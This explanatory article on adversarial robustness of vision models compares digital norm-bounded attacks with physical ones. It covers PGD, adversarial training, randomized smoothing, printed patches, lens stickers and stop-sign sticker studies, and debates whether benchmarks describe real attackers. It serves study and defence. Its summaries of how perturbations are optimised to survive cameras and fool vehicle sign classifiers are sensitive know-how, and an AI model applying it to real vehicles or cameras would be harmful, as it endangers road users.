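# Digital robustness and physical risk when attackers can reach the camera

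## What do digital robustness, physical attack and camera access mean?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers have studied it most in computer vision, where the model is usually a neural network that takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a label such as "stop sign". Cars, robots and surveillance systems act on such labels. Most measurements of robustness let the attacker edit the numbers in a stored image, within a small limit. A real attacker is more likely to have a printer, a torch or brief access to the camera. Justin Gilmer and colleagues have argued that the usual measurement describes few real attackers. In 2019, Juncheng Li, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter described an attack that places a translucent sticker on the lens, altering everything the camera sees.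 How far results on stored images apply to such physical attacks depends on exactly what those results measure.

### Adversarial examples and the standard problem

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong, though a person usually still sees the original content. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a search for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error. The search found changes that people could hardly perceive. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

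Every claim about such attacks rests on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is able to change. The standard one in vision is short. Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker looks for a change d that solves

> maximise L(f(x + d), y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the attacker's budget. A change within this budget is called a norm-bounded perturbation.

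*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the defender's problem as choosing model parameters that minimise the average, over the data, of the worst loss an attacker can cause. The paper represents the attacker's limit as a general set S of allowed changes. S can be defined by a norm limit, or it can be the realizable set, meaning the image changes an attacker can produce with the physical means available, such as a printer or a sticker. The mathematics is the same for either choice, and most disagreements in this field can usefully be thought of as disagreements about which set to use.

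Researchers mostly use two norms to measure the change to an image. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2, or Euclidean, norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, if an image has four grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and an attacker raises one by 3 and lowers another by 4, the L∞ norm of the change is 4 and the L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5.

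The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two changes to a real image in opposite orders. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8 gives an L∞ norm of 8 and an L2 norm of about 443, while changing a single number from 0 to 255 gives 255 on both. The second change is therefore about 32 times larger by L∞ but smaller by L2. Papers often rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so 8 becomes 8/255 and an L2 norm of 255 becomes 1.0. A change with an L2 norm of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

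Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for why such small changes matter. It starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who pushes every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They hypothesized that deep networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen, and their main evidence was that a very crude attack based on this hypothesis worked.

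### The basic attacks and defences

That crude attack is the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, often from a random starting point. After each step, it moves the image back into the allowed set if necessary and computes a new gradient. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and kept reaching similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

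Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer runs an attack on the training images at each step and teaches the network the correct labels for the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues did this with PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8 out of 255. With ordinary training, their network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. After adversarial training, it labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. These figures are from 2017 and are useful mainly for showing how the same network's accuracy can fall as the attack gets stronger.

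Digital robustness is a model's accuracy under the strongest norm-bounded digital attack that the evaluator can find. The measured accuracy depends on the evaluator because a better attack can always lower it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the field has a history of publishing defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

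Randomized smoothing avoids this problem, for one norm, by proof. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most frequent class (or a lower bound on it) and pB the probability of the runner-up (or an upper bound). Then no change with an L2 norm below

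> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64 on the 0-to-1 scale, enough room to change one pixel by 163 out of 255. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph benchmark, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier that was both right and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images, at the price of dropping to 67% on unaltered ones. The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate holds with very high probability and falls just short of certainty. It also ends exactly at the edge of the L2 ball. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with nothing more known about the underlying classifier than those probabilities, nobody can certify any larger region that contains the ball.

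Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and any defence added to it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between. A black-box attacker can compute an attack on a substitute model and use it against the target, though this is usually less effective. For example, the CIFAR-10 network above had 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD computed on the network itself, but 64.2% when the attack was computed on an independently trained copy.

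A targeted attack tries to make a model give a particular wrong answer, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that causes errors on many different images. Universality matters more in physical attacks than in digital ones because an attacker cannot reprint a sticker for every frame of a video.

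An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a patch to raise the average probability of a chosen class over random images, positions, scales and rotations, then printed it as a sticker. The classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker is easy to see. Because a patch replaces pixels outright, the L∞ norm of the change can approach the maximum of 255, far above a budget of 8.

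### From the scene to the machine's action

When a car approaches a stop sign, light from the sign passes through the camera's lens, which focuses it on the sensor. The sensor turns the light into raw electrical readings, and an image signal processor converts those into an ordinary colour image. A data link carries the image to a computer, where the model finds and labels the sign. A planner decides to brake, and actuators, the motors and valves that move the machine, apply the brakes. The car slows, and the camera's next image shows a slightly different scene. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes such machines as closed loops, because each action changes the observations that feed the next decision. Vehicles often have one more step before the model. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a pipeline in which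 software filters and synchronises the sensor data and may fuse the camera's images with lidar and radar readings, which an attack on the camera does not change.

A digital attack changes an image's pixel values after capture. A physical attack changes the scene, the light or the camera, so the image is already altered when it is captured. This distinction follows *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), which counts a transparent film in front of the lens as a physical attack.

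| Attacker | Point of entry | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scene-side | The scene and its lighting | Put stickers on signs, wear printed clothing, cast light or shadow on objects |
| Contact access | The lens or its cover | Touch the camera and place a sticker, film or dirt on it, without reaching electronics or software |
| Signal access | The lens, sensor and nearby electronics, from a distance | Direct light, sound or radio waves at the camera |
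| Stream access | Anywhere between the sensor and the model | Read and change the image data |

The three grades of camera access (contact, signal and stream) are this reference's own labels. Other authors classify attacks differently. Wei and colleagues, for instance, sort optical attacks by whether they add light or disturb the imaging. The boundaries are also slightly blurred, since a lamp pointed at a road sign is a scene-side attack but counts as signal access when pointed into the lens.

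Stream access gives the most control over the image but may not require going anywhere near the machine, so the grades don't rank attacks by difficulty. In the threat model of *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), the attacker has already broken into the vehicle's software and changes data on its way from sensor to model, with no physical access to the hardware. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists another attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system handles them. Someone with a lens sticker needs no knowledge of software but has to stand next to the car. Stream access is also the only grade that makes the attack digital, because the attacker changes numbers after capture, even when the target is a moving vehicle. The standard problem describes this attacker almost literally, though they may have no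 reason to keep d small.

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its intended result, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a trial. Suppose a sticker makes a model misread a sign in 90 of the 100 frames recorded as a car approaches. If each frame is a trial, the success rate is 90%. But if each sign or each drive is a trial, and the car's software needs only a few correct frames to register the sign, the attack failed in its only trial.

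An attack succeeds at the system level when it changes what the whole machine does, not just the output of one model. *AD²* (2026) formalizes this for vehicles. The attack perturbs only the camera images, while lidar, radar, satellite positioning and the other sensors work as usual, and the outcome examined is the steering, throttle and brake signal. An error in one model may not affect the vehicle's behavior. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces one route from a patch to a misread sign, then to a planning error and a broken traffic rule. It marks the step from misreading to planning error as dependent on the driving scenario and on the absence of map data.

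### Attack transfer and defence transfer

People often confuse two questions. The first is about attack transfer, or whether a change computed on stored pixels still fools the model after printing, lighting, the lens and the sensor have altered it. (Most of the literature uses "transfer" for an effect Szegedy and colleagues observed, in which an attack on one network also works on another. Here it means that an attack on a digital file also works in the physical world.) Wei and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such attacks transfer. Digital perturbations tend to be faint and to cover the whole image, and cameras have trouble capturing them clearly.

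The other question is about defence transfer, or whether a model that resists digital attacks also resists physical ones. Brown and colleagues suspected it might not, because defences at the time dealt with small changes rather than large ones like a patch.

An attack that works on image files may fail in the physical world, which is good for whoever runs the camera, but robustness to digital attacks may also fail to protect against physical ones. Suppose a faint pattern makes a classifier misread a stop sign in a file but has no effect once printed. The same classifier may still be fooled by a sticker designed for printing. Adversarial training at a budget of 8 out of 255 raises the classifier's digital robustness, but it doesn't cover changes like the sticker, so the higher score doesn't establish whether the sticker will still work. The training might help anyway if it pushes the network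 towards features that are harder to disturb in general. That can't be determined from the training formulation and has to be tested with real cameras or realistic patches.

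## Does the standard benchmark describe a real attacker?

In the standard problem, the attacker is given an image that somebody else chose and may change each pixel slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would be in that position. One of the five authors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to set up this norm-bounded problem four years earlier. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that proposed defences under roughly these rules, often claiming that the defences would make real systems more secure. They objected to that justification, but were happy for researchers to study small perturbations for other reasons, such as learning how networks fail.

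### Five kinds of attacker freedom

They define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not it resembles an image the model gets right. The threat then depends on what the attacker is free to submit, and they distinguish five cases.

| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
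| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, altered to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
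| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone streaming a boxing match illegally has to show that match, but the viewers are on the streamer's side and will put up with cropping, a wide border or footage filmed off a television. A spammer has no starting image and can build one from scratch to get past the filter. Gilmer and colleagues treat physical limits separately, since these can apply to any of the five cases. For example, a phone thief can show the phone any face they like, but they have to make it from physical materials.

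The norm-bounded problem comes closest to the indistinguishable case. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if nobody could tell the altered input from the original, and found none. Subtlety often helps attackers because they may get away with the attack for longer or find it easier to deny. But if an invisible change fails, they can try a visible one.

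A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms. So the benchmark rules out some changes that even an attacker who needed to avoid notice could use.

### The stop sign and the test set attack

Papers on small perturbations often use the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Making a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise, and the sign may not fool the model the car actually uses. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars already need to cope with missing ones.

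They apply the same reasoning to other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines gains little from a licence plate that only software misreads, because a person can review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate, or fake mud, would work on the reviewer too. An impostor at a guarded checkpoint would rather have a good prosthetic mask than patterned glasses that fool only the face recognition system.

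This is a good argument about which attack is easiest, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would use the subtler one. People can see a fallen sign and put it back up, while an altered sign might stay in place for weeks. An attacker who can touch the camera could cover the lens instead of knocking over the sign, but a car can probably detect a black image more easily than a plausible but wrong label.

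The "test set attack" takes even less effort. The attacker submits unaltered images, or waits for them to turn up, until the model makes a mistake. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed was vulnerable to this, because every defended model made some errors on unaltered test images. Many of the defences increased those errors. For example, adversarial training raised the ordinary error rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 4.8% to 12.7%. An attacker submitting random test images would need about 21 attempts on average to fool the undefended network and about 8 to fool the defended one.

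This is why Gilmer and colleagues hold that a defence which raises ordinary test error may lower security. Such a defence protects against an attacker who stays within the norm bound but helps one who doesn't use perturbations. They argue that a higher robustness score has no clear relationship to security unless the designer knows which attacker to expect. Their example is Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Twitter users fooled it with everyday objects, including a granola bar and a traffic cone, presumably without special knowledge of machine learning.

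Gilmer and a different group of colleagues had shown that, on one artificial high-dimensional dataset, an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model's test error was below one in a hundred million. Networks trained on that dataset were already about as robust in the L2 norm as their test error allowed, so making them much more robust required reducing that error. Nobody had shown that test error limits robustness as tightly for photographs.

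### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about test error, and the paper gives his view in a separate subsection. The others thought a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that volume is usually irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, picks a single point near each image. These points have no volume, but most undefended models misclassify them and an attacker can find them directly. He argued that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models.

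He also thought that the usual test set is a poor guide to deployment, because it contains no attackers. Designers should instead estimate how often attackers will be present and choose a model accordingly. If p is the share of inputs that come from an attacker and every error costs the same, a defence is worth having when

> p × (accuracy gained on attacked inputs) > (1 − p) × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs)

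*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) compares the same type of network trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The ordinary network labelled 93.07% of unaltered images correctly and 2.25% of images attacked with PGD. The adversarially trained one scored 82.60% and 51.59%. The defence lowers accuracy by 10.47 percentage points on ordinary images and raises it by 49.34 on attacked ones, so it raises overall accuracy if more than about 17.5% of inputs come from a PGD attacker. Against a weaker black-box attack, the threshold is about 21%. Against the test set attack, the defence never raises overall accuracy, because the attacked images are ordinary images.

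Few cameras face an attacker in a sixth of their frames. But if misreading a stop sign under attack does much more harm than the average error, a far lower rate of attack could justify the defence.

Goodfellow's criteria seem to suit physical attacks better than volume does. Someone who prints a sticker has one design and needs it to work repeatedly, when they choose. An ordinary error that occurs unpredictably is little use to them, though it can still hurt the people in the car.

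### Why keep testing against small perturbations?

One reason is that a computer can score the test automatically. An image very close to a photograph of a cat also shows a cat, so millions of altered images can be scored without anyone looking at them. A computer can't check in the same way whether a change is "content-preserving" or "non-suspicious". Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm-bounded version as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions amounted to training directly on the metric, and they didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

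More recent defences of the toy problem come from research on what replaced it, attacks on language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. An attack on a language model succeeds if the model writes something harmful, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. The attacker may type anything, and the company that runs the model may change it without notice. With images, everyone could agree on the rules and compare results, yet the problem remains largely unsolved. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe norm limits as "tractable but incomplete". They note that an attacker with no limits could defeat any defence by swapping the picture for a different one. Testing without limits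 is therefore mainly useful for checking the test itself, since the evaluation must be flawed if a defence appears to survive.

Rando and colleagues call resistance to small perturbations a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. Whether it is necessary depends on the attacker. If attackers can submit any file, they can use any small perturbation, so a model that fails on small perturbations also fails against them. But an attacker with a printer can't physically reproduce most faint pixel patterns, so a poor digital score doesn't prove that a camera is vulnerable to physical attacks.

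Small perturbations can also be worth studying for what they reveal about models. A network that changes its answer because of differences people can't see is evidently not recognising objects the way people do. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that basic research on such failures may later matter for security. The whole group agrees that errors found by optimisation are still errors and worth removing where possible.

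The remaining argument is that a defender should assume a strong attacker. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and got around seven of them. Many of these defences made gradients useless to standard attacks without removing the models' errors, so they would have passed a test that used only those attacks. Schwinn and colleagues connect this argument to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. They add that full knowledge allows the strongest attacks, which measure a defence most accurately.

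Kerckhoffs's principle justifies generous assumptions about what the attacker knows, but not the norm bound itself. An evaluator could give an attacker complete knowledge of the model and restrict them to stickers. That would follow the principle just as well and describe a physical attacker much better, though it would be harder to score automatically.

The choice of test also matters to regulators. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems and mentions adversarial examples by name, but *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify how to test for them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed attack tests could invalidate any certificate based on them, and proposes a common procedure for finding the attacks that come closest to a model's worst case. Better attacks would make norm-bounded scores more accurate, but a certificate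 could still rest on such a score even if the machine's likely attackers would use stickers and lamps.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) investigated whether anyone outside research uses these methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples or gradients. They also asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate real ones. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data.

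Two researchers also went through 100 pages that had got past the detector and tried to work out how. They found simple techniques like blurring, cropping and misspelling, some of them decades old. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) points out that these were guesses about the attackers' methods, which only the attackers could confirm. The pile of uncertain cases might also have missed very good adversarial examples, because those would leave the detector confident and wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

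They argue that attackers use simple techniques for economic reasons. Attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources, and computing power is only one of those resources. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used just 320 queries to the detector but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than optimisation. Research papers tend to report the number of queries but not people's time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at the main security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

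Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both see the model and submit inputs, which a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could see the model. Query limits tended to be either very strict or absent. About 36% allowed no queries, roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% had no limit. Many published black-box attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Under 5% of respondents reported a limit in that range, though systems with no limit are also open to those attacks. Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six types of attack they considered were possible in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they really do.

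The survey measured access that companies knowingly give to outsiders, and it notes that the real exposure may be larger. This matters a lot for cameras, because anyone can stand in front of a car and hold something up, even if the carmaker gives nobody access to its model. They won't see the model's output, except perhaps by watching what the car does.

Researchers were still arguing both sides in 2025 and 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) holds that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that monitor networks for intruders, since outsiders can't see the model or query it. On this view, most defences against such attacks have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the same objection and suggests that an attacker without gradients could try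 random changes and keep whichever worked best. This seems right, since an attacker who never computes a gradient may still find the same weaknesses by trial and error, given enough attempts.

Most of the direct evidence about attackers comes from phishing and spam, where people attack every day for money. This evidence is a weaker guide to who would attack a camera, because making a stranger's car misread a sign is less obviously profitable.

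### The model and the system around it

In a 2024 paper, Eykholt and colleagues complain that the usual evaluation tests the model without anything that would normally protect it. The attacker has direct, unlimited access to the model, and the defender has one chance to make it withstand every future attack. All 31 evasion defences listed in IBM's open-source library for testing robustness either filter the model's inputs or try to improve the model itself. Meanwhile, reviewers let attack papers assume almost anything. In 2023, two major security conferences accepted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences. Eykholt had earlier co-written the stop sign sticker study that Gilmer and colleagues criticised, and the 2024 paper lists a version of that attack among those that assume too much access.

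The main example is an attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detection model and at least 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140 entries. Anyone who has the rest probably works in the hospital's IT department and could bypass the detector.

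To show what a system can add, they tested a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if two are suspiciously similar. Attacks tend to trigger it because they submit many slightly different versions of one image. Without the monitor, PGD eventually fooled an adversarially trained network in all 100 trials, each an attempt on one image. With it, PGD succeeded in 7 trials before the alarm went off, and a black-box attack succeeded in 13. Attackers could improve their chances by sending harmless images between attack steps. With 35 rounds of these between steps, PGD succeeded in 25 trials, and with longer gaps it succeeded almost every time, so the monitor only slowed it down.

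The PGD result is somewhat artificial, since an attacker who can compute a model's gradients usually has a copy of it and can work offline. Eykholt and colleagues also leave out attackers who train a substitute model using innocent-looking queries. The method doesn't suit cameras very well either, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical even when nobody is attacking, and someone who buys the same model of car can experiment on it in private. The broader complaint still applies to cameras, though, because a car may have maps, other sensors and a planner that could catch a misread sign. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already said that it was unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems, and that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

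### Where attackers control exact pixels

Some attackers can set every pixel, such as someone who uploads a picture to a website or a spammer who attaches an image to an email. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who try to get prohibited pictures past a social network's filter, including intimate images posted to harass someone. The standard benchmark describes these attackers' control over the file roughly correctly, but it probably overstates their knowledge, since the network can keep its model secret and ban an account after the first attempt.

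The benchmark also restricts attackers in a way the website wouldn't. The person in a harassing image has to be recognisable, but the image can have an obvious border or pattern. In *Rethinking adversarial examples*, Jabary (2025) tested visible geometric masks modelled on the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The masks caused errors about as often as existing attacks and took much less computing power to make.

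Attackers sometimes get inside information. Eykholt and colleagues describe several cases from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, left source code and credentials exposed on a badly configured server. The email security company Proofpoint put its spam model's scores in message headers, which let researchers train a substitute model and use it to design emails that evaded the original. Security researchers found both problems, so these cases show that white-box or near-white-box attacks are possible, but they don't show that criminals use them.

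In one case in the collection, from 2018, two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to make lifelike images of other people's faces. They passed the images straight to a face recognition system using a modified phone that bypassed its own camera. They then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. This was a form of stream access, so they controlled every pixel the model received. They had no reason to keep their changes small, and Eykholt and colleagues describe the method as closer to brute force than to a computed perturbation.

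Small computed perturbations require much more of an attacker. In a talk for security practitioners, Mathis Hammel said that the attacker needs white-box access to the model and that the altered image has to reach it with every bit intact. An uploaded file can arrive intact if the website doesn't process it first, but a printed sign can't, because the model receives only a camera's picture of it.

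## Do attacks computed on pixels still work after passing through a camera?

In 2016 and 2017, researchers disagreed about how much of an attack's effect remains after printing and photography, and their experiments still shape how people test physical attacks.

### Photographs of printed pages

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet classes. They printed the altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, pointed roughly straight at the paper in ordinary indoor light. Software then used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out the images. They took no steps to make the attacks survive this process.

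They compared the fast gradient sign method with two iterative attacks. The basic iterative method works much like PGD, while the least-likely-class method takes small steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives their results for about 100 random images per attack, with an L∞ budget of 16 out of 255.

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of the printouts | Destruction rate |
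|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of successful attack images that the network classifies correctly after someone prints and photographs them. An attack image is successful if the network classified the original correctly but misclassified the altered file.

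The attack that worked best on digital files worked worst once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative attacks rely on subtler changes, which printing and photography destroy more easily. This affects how to interpret a digital robustness score, because the score here would have been based on the attack least useful to someone who had to print the images.

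Choosing images on which an attack worked especially well digitally could also make it fail more often once the images were photographed. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate rose to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack but fell to 5.1% for the fast method.

They also applied simple changes to the files one at a time. Altering brightness or contrast undid under 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and under 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks.

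### Changing the distance and angle

A phone held squarely over a page is an easy case for the attacker. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested conditions closer to driving. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it.

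Researchers altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the printouts from two distances. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with the iterative attack. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack made little difference. The destruction rate, which is the share of successful digital attacks that fail after being printed and photographed, rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one.

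However, YOLO already missed most of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so the attack had little room to show an effect. Moving farther away didn't always help the detector. Lu and colleagues also altered signs to fool a separate sign classifier, which produced coarser patterns. When they used the fast method, the detection rate for these altered signs was 47% at half a metre, compared with 67% for unaltered signs, and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 30%. They concluded that a pattern works best at a particular distance and weakens when the camera is closer or farther away.

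For a road test, the researchers fixed printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and got it right in the rest. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over many frames. They also admitted that their attack wasn't ideal, because it was partly optimised to change outputs unrelated to stop signs. The result was good evidence that existing attacks were unreliable on the road, but it left open whether someone could design a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

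### Optimising over many views

Two groups posted answers that same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the changes in viewpoint into the attack itself. Let x be the original image or surface pattern, x′ the altered one and c the label the attacker wants. Let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or added noise, drawn from a range T that the attacker chooses. The attacker solves

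> maximise E[ log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ] over x′, with t drawn from T

where E is the average over transformations, P is the model's probability for label c, d measures how different the two versions look and λ sets how much visible difference matters. At each step the computer draws a batch of random transformations, works out how x′ should change to do better under each, and moves in the average direction. They called this expectation over transformation. Brown and colleagues' "toaster" sticker used the same method.

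The averaging favours large, smooth patterns over fine noise because fine patterns cancel out when the view changes. Suppose a linear model's weights alternate between +1 and −1 along a row of pixels. An attacker who adds matching stripes of +8 and −8 raises the model's output by 8 per pixel. If the camera moves and shifts the image by one pixel, every stripe lands on the opposite weight and lowers the output by 8 per pixel, so the average change over the two views is zero. From twice as far away, each camera pixel covers two stripes, which cancel out. In a model whose weights are mostly positive in one area, a broad patch of +8 placed there keeps most of its effect in both cases.

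An attacker who can't use fine patterns has fewer options and usually has to make bigger changes. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. No perturbation, however large, could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

In simulation, they altered 1,000 flat images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. The network gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%. They then had two objects, a turtle and a baseball, 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59. It classified the turtle correctly in two photographs and the baseball in ten.

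This answered the objection about angle very well, since the simulated turtle could face any direction. It answered the objection about distance less well. During optimisation, the distance to the camera varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance.

### Stickers on real stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) gave another answer in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the study whose stop sign attack Gilmer and colleagues later criticised as an unlikely crime. Eykholt's team also averaged over conditions, but they included photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, because they worried that purely synthetic transformations would miss subtle physical effects.

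They added two restrictions to the optimisation. A mask confined the changes to chosen areas of the sign, shaped to pass for graffiti. A penalty discouraged colours the printer couldn't reproduce. For each colour in the design, the penalty multiplied the distances to every printable colour, so a colour the printer could match exactly added nothing.

Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made one classifier label it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. Some margins were narrow, such as 37% confidence for "Speed Limit 45" against 31% for "Stop" from 5 feet at a 45-degree angle. Eykholt and colleagues then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and checked every tenth frame. The attack produced the intended label in 84.8% of these frames, and a similar attack on a second classifier did so in 87.5%. A majority vote over frames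 wouldn't have corrected errors this frequent.

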